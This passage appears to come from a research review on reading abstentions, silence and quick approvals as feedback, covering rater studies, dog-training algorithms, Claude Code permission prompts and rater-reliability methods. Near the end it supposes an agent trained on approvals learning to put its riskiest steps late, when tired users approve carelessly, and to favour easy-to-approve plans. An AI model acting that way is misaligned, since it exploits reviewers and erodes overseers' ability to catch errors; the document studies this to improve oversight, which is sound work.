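The studies probably also define a draw differently. Tang and colleagues allow only a win, a loss or a draw, with no separate category for Arena's "both are bad" votes. Those votes made up 15.5% to 23.3% of the total in the study of voters' rising standards. Adding them to a tie rate of 11.4% gives 27% to 35%, close to the share of draws in the larger study. If that study counted these votes as draws, the link between draws and closeness in strength would be weaker, since a strong model and a weak one can both fail on the same question.

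Ignoring draws may also have helped because rating systems handle them badly. Three of the four systems treat a draw as half a win for each model, which shrinks real gaps, as in the earlier calculation. The fourth, TrueSkill, models draws explicitly and improved least, by 0.5%. But Glicko-2, which doesn't, improved by only 0.7%, so this explanation is tentative.

The two studies are about chatbots, while a reward model scores individual replies. If two chatbots correctly name the capital of France, their replies are about equally good even if one chatbot is far better overall. A draw on that question is poor evidence about how the chatbots compare, but good evidence that the two replies are similar in quality. A developer could reasonably ignore draws when ranking chatbots and still use them to train a reward model.

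### When abstentions mark a boundary

Abstentions can also help a system decide where to draw a line. Suppose a company wants to learn how violent a message must be before its chatbot should block it. It rates messages from 0 to 1 by how violent they are, and the correct boundary is 0.3. Raters easily approve messages near 0 and hesitate most around 0.3. If they say "I can't tell" more often there, their abstentions show roughly where the boundary is.

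Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Raters may abstain or give wrong labels, but the algorithm assumes that abstention never becomes less likely closer to the boundary, and that the labels people do give are at least as accurate as a coin flip. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole scale, from 0 to 1, and mark the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along.
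2. Request a label at each of the three points, repeatedly, and record both the labels and the abstentions.
3. If raters answer significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be nearer the midpoint, so discard the lowest quarter of the scale. If they answer significantly more often at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint, discard the highest quarter.
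4. Apply a similar test to the labels. If most labels at the quarter point are "allow", the boundary is higher, so discard the lowest quarter. If most labels at the three-quarter point are "block", discard the highest quarter.
5. As soon as any test is significant, repeat the process on the remaining three-quarters of the scale. Stop when the remaining section is narrow enough, and return its midpoint.

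To locate the boundary within 0.01, the algorithm has to shrink the scale about 14 times. The number of requests in each round depends on how quickly the tests become significant. Let x be the distance from the boundary. Suppose that raters answer with probability x^α, and that their labels are wrong with probability at most (1 − x^β) / 2. Apart from constants and logarithms, finding the boundary within ε takes about

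(1 / ε)^(α + 2β) requests using labels

(1 / ε)^α requests using abstentions

If α and β are both 1, making the estimate ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many requests when the system learns from labels, but only about ten times as many when it learns from abstentions. Labels close to the boundary are almost coin flips, so it takes many of them to detect a slight majority. Answers are also rare there, but a message twice as far from the boundary gets twice as many, and that difference is easier to detect.

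Yan and colleagues also compare a rater who abstains when unsure with one who guesses just as often. If abstaining and guessing depend on distance from the boundary in the same way, locating the boundary ten times as precisely takes ten times as many requests to the first rater and 100 times as many to the second. This is another reason to allow abstention, provided that people abstain because a case is near the boundary.

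### When people abstain for other reasons

If abstention is equally common across a stretch of the scale, it gives no information about where in that stretch the boundary lies. Yan and colleagues give the example of a 68% abstention rate everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Their algorithm then relies on the labels it does receive, so it needs more requests but still finds the boundary.

Abstention is more dangerous when it peaks away from the boundary. Suppose raters find violent messages distressing and refuse to read them, so the share who answer falls steadily from 100% at 0 to zero at 1. In the first round, 75% answer at 0.25 and 50% at 0.5, so the algorithm discards everything below 0.25. The next quarter point is about 0.44 and the next midpoint about 0.63, where 56% and 38% answer. If the difference between those rates becomes significant before the labels give a clear result, the algorithm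 discards everything below 0.44, including the true boundary at 0.3. It never returns to a discarded section, so even perfect labels can't correct the mistake. The chatbot would then let through messages that raters wanted it to block.

Separate buttons for "cannot judge" and "will not judge" would reduce this risk, because the system could exclude refusals from its search. The algorithm also assumes that a repeated request can get a different response. A person who can't judge a message today will probably give the same answer tomorrow, so the system would need many raters for each message.

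Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, study the case in which asking again doesn't help. The system has a fixed number of requests, and an abstention uses one up. It learns one model of the labels and another of the chance that the labeler abstains, then uses both to choose the next item. One version of the method picks the item with the highest value of

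1 − r² − (1 − r)² × (sum of the squared probabilities of the labels)

where r is the estimated chance of abstention. For an item with two equally likely labels, this is 0.5 if the labeler is sure to answer, 0.67 if she has a one-in-three chance of abstaining, and zero if she is sure to abstain. The method therefore prefers some risk of abstention to none, because it also values learning when the labeler abstains.

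The researchers tested their methods on sorting newsgroup posts into two topics, such as motorcycles and baseball. They simulated labelers who abstained for different reasons, and compared the results with random selection and with active learning that ignores abstention:

| Which posts the labeler skips | When the new methods did better |
|---|---|
| Posts unrelated to either topic | Above 40% abstention |
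| Easy posts | Above 50% abstention |
| Hard posts | Between 20% and 40% abstention |

At low abstention rates, learning the labeler's habits usually took more requests than it saved. The methods did much better when they began with a good estimate of those habits, including on hard posts. The researchers estimated them from the labeler's responses to the whole training set, which a new system wouldn't have. A company that has worked with the same raters before might have a similar estimate.

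Nguyen and colleagues' method had the most trouble when labelers skipped hard items, the same pattern that makes Yan and colleagues' algorithm fast. The two methods infer different things from an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues treat labels and abstentions as unrelated, so an abstention changes only the system's estimate of when the labeler abstains. The system learns to avoid the skipped posts but doesn't infer that they are near the boundary between the topics. It therefore misses useful information when people skip hard posts, although not making that inference is a sensible precaution when they skip irrelevant or distressing ones.

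A developer can check which pattern she has before using abstentions as evidence. She could give the same items to many raters and compare each item's abstention rate with the split among those who answered. If raters choose "cannot judge" most often on items that evenly divide the others, abstentions probably mark the boundary. If they often choose it on medical questions even when nearly everyone who answers agrees, the more likely cause is that they lack medical knowledge.

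## When can silence be read as approval or disapproval?

Silence is harder to interpret than an answer of "I can't tell", because its meaning depends on the person's habits and on whether she was paying attention. It is most informative when someone watches a system closely and comments on many of its actions, as a dog trainer does with a dog. Silence from a trainer who gives treats for correct moves and never scolds suggests a mistake, while silence from a trainer who only scolds suggests that the dog got it right.

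### Trainers' habits

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the move, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then sorted the training sessions by how the trainer responded more than half the time:

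| Style | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Response | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Response | Response | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Response | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

The 2014 paper describes these as 227 participants, but a longer account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), makes clear that they are sessions from about 100 people. The researchers had recruited many of these people from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behavior and ignoring bad behavior is common advice. When the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train the same dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and only 14% were reward-focused. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule for interpreting silence that suits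 one group will suit another.

Very few trainers in either group used silence to show approval. But every dog started out knowing nothing, so trainers had a lot to correct and encourage. People who supervise a system that already works well may behave differently.

### How much one silence reveals

The researchers' algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), models these habits as probabilities. It assumes that the trainer first judges whether an action was correct, and is mistaken with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ₊ if she judged the action correct, or μ₋ if she judged it wrong. Otherwise, she rewards actions she judged correct and punishes those she judged wrong.

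| Trainer's response | Probability if the action was correct | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose ε is 0.1, and the trainer is silent after 10% of the actions she judges correct and 90% of those she judges wrong. She is then silent after 18% of the actions that are actually correct and 82% of those that are actually wrong. If the system gave an action a 50% chance of being correct, her silence should lower that to 18%. If she had the opposite habits, her silence should raise it to 82%. A reward raises it to 90% whatever her style, because the term 1 − μ₊ appears in both columns and cancels. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, her silence does not change the estimate.

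Users of feedback buttons are much closer to the inactive style. In the earlier thumbs example, silence follows 99% of good replies and 96% of bad ones, so it raises the chance that a reply was good from 70% to only 70.6%. A single silence is strong evidence only if the person usually responds to at least one kind of action.

### Was anyone watching?

SABL assumes that the trainer evaluates every action. If there is a 50% chance that a reward-focused trainer wasn't watching, her silence is likely whether the dog acted correctly (59%) or wrongly (91%). It then lowers the system's belief that the action was correct from 50% to 39%, whereas under SABL's assumption the belief would fall to 18%.

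What repeated silence implies depends on whether the trainer's lapses are short or long. Suppose the dog makes the same move five times in the same situation, and the trainer says nothing each time. If she misses half of all moves at random, the chance that the move is correct falls to 10%. If instead there is a 50% chance that she left the room before the first move, it falls only to 42%. After 20 silences it is almost back to 50%, because a trainer who was present would very probably have responded by then, so the silence is mostly evidence that she is absent.

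*DQN-TAMER* (2018) models both kinds of gap, with one parameter for the probability that feedback arrives at any given step and another for when the trainer leaves for good. The researchers found that earlier algorithms learned less well after the feedback ended, while theirs still learned well. Their model treats both gaps as missing feedback, not as approval or disapproval.

### Learning a trainer's style

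SABL must be given μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. Suppose the trainer has rewarded the dog several times for running left when a rat comes from the left, so running left is probably correct there. I-SABL can then check how she responded to other moves in that situation. If she was usually silent when the dog ran the wrong way, she is probably reward-focused, and her silences about other rats probably mark mistakes too.

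The algorithm starts with a guess about the correct moves and calculates how plausible each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ is under that guess. It then revises the guess and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. In each situation, it chooses the move with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is the weight of explicit feedback and β is the weight of a silence. β is negative if the trainer seems to be reward-focused and positive if she seems to be punishment-focused. If the style of the reward-focused trainer in the example were known for certain, her silence would count about 70% as much as a punishment.

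Loftin and colleagues compared their algorithms with others in two user studies. In the first, SABL learned the correct move for all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that ignored silence and 19% for one that scored silence as zero. SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study, so it ignored silence too, and its higher success rate is not evidence for interpreting silence. The advantage must have come from how it used rewards and punishments. SABL treats them as evidence about which move is correct, whereas the other two averaged them as if they were points.

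The second study is the better test of learning from silence, because its two algorithms differed mainly in whether they did so. I-SABL learned every move in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL's lead appeared late in training, which makes sense because it first has to learn the trainer's style. Most participants had experience of training dogs, and in 71% of sessions the trainer was reward-focused in both halves. The gain would probably be smaller among people like the Mechanical Turk workers, who responded to most mistakes.

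Users decided when to stop, either because the dog had learned enough or because they thought it never would. Only 71 of the 126 people in the first study and 26 of the 43 in the second completed at least one session. The success rates therefore cover only people who persisted, and partly reflect their patience. If others gave up because their dogs weren't learning, the rates are too high, and we can't tell from the studies whether this affected all the algorithms equally.

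The researchers also simulated trainers who followed the SABL model exactly, with an error rate of 5%. The system had to identify which of 192 behaviors the trainer wanted in a grid world. The table gives the average number of steps this took:

| Trainer's style | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, assuming the right style | SABL, assuming the opposite style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
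| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | 51 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled learning time, but misreading it usually prevented learning. A developer who doesn't know what people's silence means should therefore ignore it. I-SABL avoids most of the harm from both mistakes, although the simulated trainers in these tests never looked away.

### Telling people what silence will mean

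A developer can also try to decide in advance what silence will mean. *Machine Semiotics* (2020) describes a heating system that treats the user's silence as agreement with its current setting. This works only if she is awake, at home and aware of the rule.

In Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 26 volunteers watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. On average they were silent 30% of the time. At first they had no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same moves again, on mirror images of the same two boards. To measure how useful the feedback was, the researchers gave it to a learning algorithm and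 averaged its score over 1,000 games:

| Instructions | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No human feedback | 426 | 354 |
| No rule about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The "silence means good" rule made people's feedback less useful, while the opposite rule made little difference. One possible reason is that people under the first rule were told they could stay silent while Pac-Man was playing reasonably well, and to press the approval key only when they were sure a move was the best one. The reported margins of error understate the uncertainty, because only 13 people followed each rule and the 30 computer runs per person are treated as independent. The scores also measure how useful the feedback was under each instruction, not how an algorithm should interpret silence. Still, they suggest that announcing a rule can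 change the feedback people give as well as what their silence means.

### Choosing one response over another

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does as a choice among the options she had. If she is watching a robot, she may be able to switch it off or do nothing. Doing nothing lets the robot finish what it was about to do, so

P(she does nothing) = exp(β r(continue)) / [ exp(β r(continue)) + exp(β r(stop)) ]

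where r is the reward of each outcome and β is now how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with her silence counting as a vote for letting the robot continue.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that continuing is better than stopping by 2 or worse by 2. If she doesn't switch it off, the chance that continuing is better rises to 88%. The formula has no place for a person who isn't looking, however. If she watches only a tenth of the time, the chance rises to just 52%. (Even strong evidence that she would approve may not amount to permission.)

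When a person can respond in several ways, her choice among them is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice, and model it as

P(she uses feedback type i) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward she can expect from using it)

In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing lava. A person can correct its path or switch it off, but every available correction leads through lava. Suppose stopping is worth 0 and the best correction is worth +2 if lava is a minor problem and −2 if it is a serious one. At β₀ = 1, the person would switch the robot off 12% of the time if lava is minor and 88% of the time if it is serious. If the robot thought the two cases equally likely, seeing the person switch it off instead of correcting it would raise its estimate of the chance that lava is serious to 88%. A robot that considered only the choice between "off" and "do nothing" would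 miss this evidence about lava.

In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, robots learned the rewards better when they took into account which type of feedback the simulated people chose to give, as long as those people chose it for a reason. Robots that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly when it was random. The researchers acknowledge that real people may also choose the response that takes the least effort.

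A chatbot user may rewrite a poor reply herself instead of clicking thumbs-down or asking again. That could mean the reply needed only a small fix, but only if she had considered the other options and knew that she could give feedback. Most of the inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed did not know that they could.

### Letting the robot drive

Non-intervention is stronger evidence when someone's job is to intervene. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, have an expert supervise a robot car and take the wheel when necessary. The expert then steers the car back to safety and returns control. As they describe it, some earlier methods learned only from the stretches in which the human was driving. Theirs also learns from the rest, by sorting each drive into three kinds of data:

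1. The early part of the robot's driving, when the expert did nothing, is "good enough".
2. The last part before the takeover is bad. The developer can also label the start of the expert's own driving as a bad situation to be in.
3. The expert's actions during the takeover are examples to imitate.

The system learns a penalty for each action in each situation. Training pushes the penalty for good-enough actions below a fixed threshold and the penalty for bad ones above it. When the expert takes over, training makes the penalty for the expert's action lower than for the alternatives. In tests with a simulated car and a real one, the system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert driving.

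When an expert supervising a robot's driving doesn't intervene, it is sensible to read this only as "good enough". The expert might have taken a corner differently but didn't think the robot's way was worth correcting. A system that treated non-intervention as full approval would learn to copy its own mediocre driving.

The method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region. Suppose the robot drives for 20 seconds before a takeover, and the developer labels the last 10% of that time as bad. If the expert needed three seconds to notice the problem and react, one second of dangerous driving gets the label "good enough". If she looked at her phone for ten seconds, the error is much larger. An anxious expert causes the opposite problem by taking over while the car is still driving acceptably. A developer could measure reaction times to choose the cutoff,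 but this wouldn't reveal when the expert was distracted.

### Why feedback fades

Trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves. They may be tired, or they may see less reason to comment on something the learner now does reliably. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action against the learner's past performance. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two attempts, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third attempt, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and their average ratings for the first step of the last attempt were:

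| Dog's earlier behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step therefore drew praise if it improved on the learner's current behavior and criticism if it didn't. The researchers model this with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose a correct move is worth 10 and a mistake is worth 0. If the learner is right half the time, a correct move has an advantage of 5 and a mistake has an advantage of −5. If the learner is right 90% of the time, the advantages are 1 and −9, so praise should fade as the learner improves while criticism of mistakes continues.

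If a trainer speaks up only when the advantage is above 2 or below −2, she responds to everything at first and later only to mistakes. Her style changes from balanced to punishment-focused, and her silence, which meant nothing at first, comes to mean approval. In the first study with the virtual dog, trainers switched from a reward-focused to a balanced style in 7% of sessions and in the other direction in 3%. One trainer explained having tolerated mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished them once it had learned. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's style stays the same, so it could misinterpret silences after a change in style.

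The ratings don't show that people fall silent for this reason, because the workers had to rate every step. To tell satisfaction from fatigue, a developer could look at how people respond to clear errors, such as code that fails its tests. If a programmer still objects to these, her silence about other work probably means she finds it acceptable. If she doesn't object to clear errors, she has probably stopped checking.

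MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, changes the learner's behavior in proportion to the feedback, so silence causes no change, whether the trainer is satisfied or has left. Scoring silence as zero and averaging it with the other feedback is riskier. If a trainer praises a move five times and then says nothing the next 45 times, the move's average score falls from 1 to 0.1. The learner would then replace the move she had taught with an alternative that she once praised by accident, because the learner hasn't tried that alternative since and its average is still 1.

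### Leaving a default in place

Software often shows a suggested answer that the user can change. A user who leaves it alone may agree with it or may not have bothered to check. *Bsmooth* (Gonçalves and Jagadish, 2016) studied this with a film database that has to guess what people mean by search terms such as "tom hanks", which could name a person, a character or a film. For each of 62 terms, ten paid workers chose a meaning from a list with nothing selected, and ten others saw the same list with the system's best guess already selected.

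Preselecting the system's guess raised the share of workers who chose it by about 5 percentage points on average. Preselecting the system's worst guess instead also had an effect of about 5 points. The researchers conclude that leaving a default in place is nearly as informative as choosing it.

That conclusion depends on how many people check the default. The system's best guess was correct for 60% of the terms. Suppose 5% of people accept whatever they see and everyone else corrects wrong guesses. A guess left in place is then correct 97% of the time. If 60% of people accept whatever they see, it is correct only 71% of the time. The workers in this study were paid a little to do a short task whose only purpose was to choose a meaning. Someone who wants to get on with her search has less reason to check.

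### Moving on in a conversation

In conversations with language models, the user's next message can help show whether they were paying attention. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people played a game with a model that can process images. Both saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select, usually over several turns. After each round of games, a copy of the original model read the conversations and judged from the person's next message whether each selection had gone well. It was told to count words such as "good" and "yes" as positive feedback, and to do the same when the person simply moved on to the next stage.

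The researchers then trained the model on the selections judged positive and repeated the process. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of moving on from that of explicit praise, so it doesn't show how much the model learned from people's lack of complaint. But this kind of silence is easier to interpret than an unused feedback button, because a player who describes the next shape is still there and has probably seen the last selection.

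The method has to exclude the last selection in each game because no message follows it. A game ends successfully as soon as the model has selected exactly the right shapes, so the method excludes a correct selection from every successful game. Applied to an ordinary chatbot, it could likewise exclude many of the best replies if satisfied users tend to leave once they have what they need.

Moving on may also mean something different outside the game. Players had a fixed goal, so going on to the next shape usually meant that the last selection was right. Chen and colleagues point out that chatbot users may turn to another task whether a reply succeeds or fails. If a programmer asks for help with a bug and then asks about something else, she may have fixed the bug or given up on it. A developer could check what happened next, such as whether she kept the suggested code or came back to the same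 bug the following day.

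## How much does a low-effort answer tell the system?

A low-effort answer looks like any other in the log, so a user who presses "Approve" only to dismiss a prompt appears to have given permission. Her click is informative only to the extent that she approves acceptable actions more often than unacceptable ones.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

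These figures alone don't prove that people were careless about commands. If 97% of commands are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and a user may reject a plan just to change one step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which tells people less than a plan or a preview of changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what she was approving.

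Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

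Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The fall during a session may partly be a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked, and someone who blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. Auto mode's 89% catch rate also depends on which commands were tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that approval fatigue is real but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

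The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. They also had nothing of their own at risk, so the lack of stakes probably doesn't fully explain the 13.6% rate. Yan used few prompts, written in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions should have been denied. But buying an unrequested lounge pass is a different kind of mistake from running a destructive command, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

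### What one approval is worth

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and reviewers approve 86.4% of those and 97% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, they approve about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,603 of the 9,900 safe ones. An approved command is then dangerous 0.89% of the time, barely less than before anyone looked at it. In general,

odds of danger after approval = odds before × (share of dangerous commands approved / share of safe commands approved)

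| Reviewer | Dangerous blocked | Safe approved | Danger after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 97% | 0.98% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 97% | 0.89% |
| Participant in Yan's study | 59.6% | 94.1% | 0.43% |
| Attentive reviewer | 90% | 97% | 0.10% |

About 20 independent approvals from average testers would lower the estimated chance of danger as much as one approval from the attentive reviewer. Asking the same tester 20 times wouldn't have this effect, because her later answers would largely repeat her first. A rejection from an average tester is more informative than an approval, since it raises the estimated chance of danger from 1% to 4.4%.

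The calculation combines the 97% rate from real users with the 13.6% rate from paid testers. If the testers blocked 13.6% of safe commands too, their approvals carried no information. If real users protecting their own files would block half of dangerous commands, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous to 0.52%. A company would need both rates from the same people to know how informative their approvals are.

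A careless approval can also cover future requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time. It recommends that developers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

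### Checking without finding the problem

Carelessness isn't the only problem, so a developer can't trust an answer just because it shows signs of effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well effort predicts success. In their study, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

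Participants nearly always did some checking of their own, but often not the kind that would reveal the defect. The researchers followed 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
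| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts where they missed the defect. Skill mattered more than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

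Time spent is a better indicator than confidence of whether someone caught the defect, but it is flawed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. Typing would be a misleading measure of effort, because people spent 62% of the time not typing in successful attempts, perhaps reading and thinking, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones.

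### When approvals become training labels

Suppose a developer trains an agent with one point for each action that a user approves and none for each one she rejects. At the rates above, a safe command earns 0.97 points on average and a dangerous one earns 0.864, about 0.11 less. If finishing a task also earns one point, a dangerous shortcut that makes success 15 percentage points more likely raises the agent's average score. If reviewers blocked 90% of dangerous commands, a dangerous command would earn 0.87 points less than a safe one, and the same shortcut would lower the score.

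After 50 prompts, danger lowers the score by only 0.02 points. An agent trained this way could therefore learn to leave its riskiest steps until late in a session, even if nobody intended it to exploit tired users.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a broader feedback loop. As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and follow less of what is happening, so they get worse at spotting the rare errors that supervision is meant to catch. If developers treat people's quick approvals as signs of success, training can favor whatever makes approval easy, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These make careful review even harder, and the next round of labels becomes less reliable still.

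A habit that reviewers share does more harm than random carelessness, as when raters all choose the longer reply. If tired reviewers prefer whichever plan is easiest to skim, they can choose a worse plan over a better one.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorize steps in a plan already under way. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and answer that explanations help only if people have the attention and skill to use them. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. They respond that training on the preferences of worn-out raters would reward the conditions that weakened the raters' oversight. This reply is strong against training that relies on approvals,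 but weaker against an automated check that doesn't learn from them.

The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. The falling block rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with people losing attention within a session, but it can't show that they lose skills over months. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between experience with AI agents and success at fixing hidden defects, although with 36 participants they could easily have missed one. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential, and they don't test whether training on approvals from tired people produces the plans they describe.

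### Estimating how carefully people answer

When several people judge the same items, a developer can estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choice for each item. It uses that guess to estimate how often each rater chooses each possible answer when a given answer is correct. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

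Suppose two hasty raters, each right 55% of the time, choose reply A, while a careful one who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the evidence for each is

A: 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.015

B: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.192

B is therefore better with probability 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.015), or about 93%, even though A has the majority.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to comparisons for training language models. It scores each rater by averaging her success rates across the possible correct answers. For the average Claude Code tester, using the 97% from real users, this gives (97% + 13.6%) / 2, or about 55%. Someone who approved everything would score 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If one command in 100 were dangerous, the tester would be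 right 96% of the time, and someone who approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that, in a test with simulated raters, the Dawid–Skene method recovered correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. Real raters are harder to model. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, the method does not measure how difficult each item is, so a rater who is assigned the hardest comparisons can look careless. The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. On questions of value, a rater with an unusual opinion can look unreliable simply because she disagrees with most of the others.

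People also take more care over some tasks than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A reliability score based on someone's code reviews may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they make permission decisions.

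Planted test items, whose correct answers the developer knows, measure performance directly. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers put three such items in every batch of 30 posts. Each item told raters which label to select, and the researchers excluded the work of anyone who failed two. A rater who reads only half the posts has a 50% chance of passing a batch under this rule, even without lucky guesses, so identifying her takes several batches. Passing also shows only that she read the instructions in the test items, not that she judged the other posts well.

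Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic's study did with its dangerous commands. They warn that employers could use the results to monitor workers, and that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure. Telling someone that she missed a planted error might also make her more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. (Only six people were in the second group.)

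### Does discounting quick answers punish experts?

Response time is the easiest measure of effort to collect. Wu and colleagues removed 251 of their survey submissions for being too fast. The times seemed to form two groups, so they fitted a statistical curve to each and set the cutoff at 13 minutes, close to where a submission was equally likely to belong to either group. Someone who finished just below the cutoff therefore had a nearly even chance of belonging to the slower group.

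Experts can be quick too, so a fast answer isn't necessarily a careless one. Suppose that 50 of 100 raters are slow and right 80% of the time. The other 50 are fast, but 20 of them are experts who are right 95% of the time and 30 are careless and right half the time. The fast raters are right 68% of the time overall, so a developer who looked only at speed would discount them all, including the 20 best raters. The developer could usually tell the two fast groups apart by planting ten items that require judgment, because an expert would get nine or ten right and a careless rater about five.

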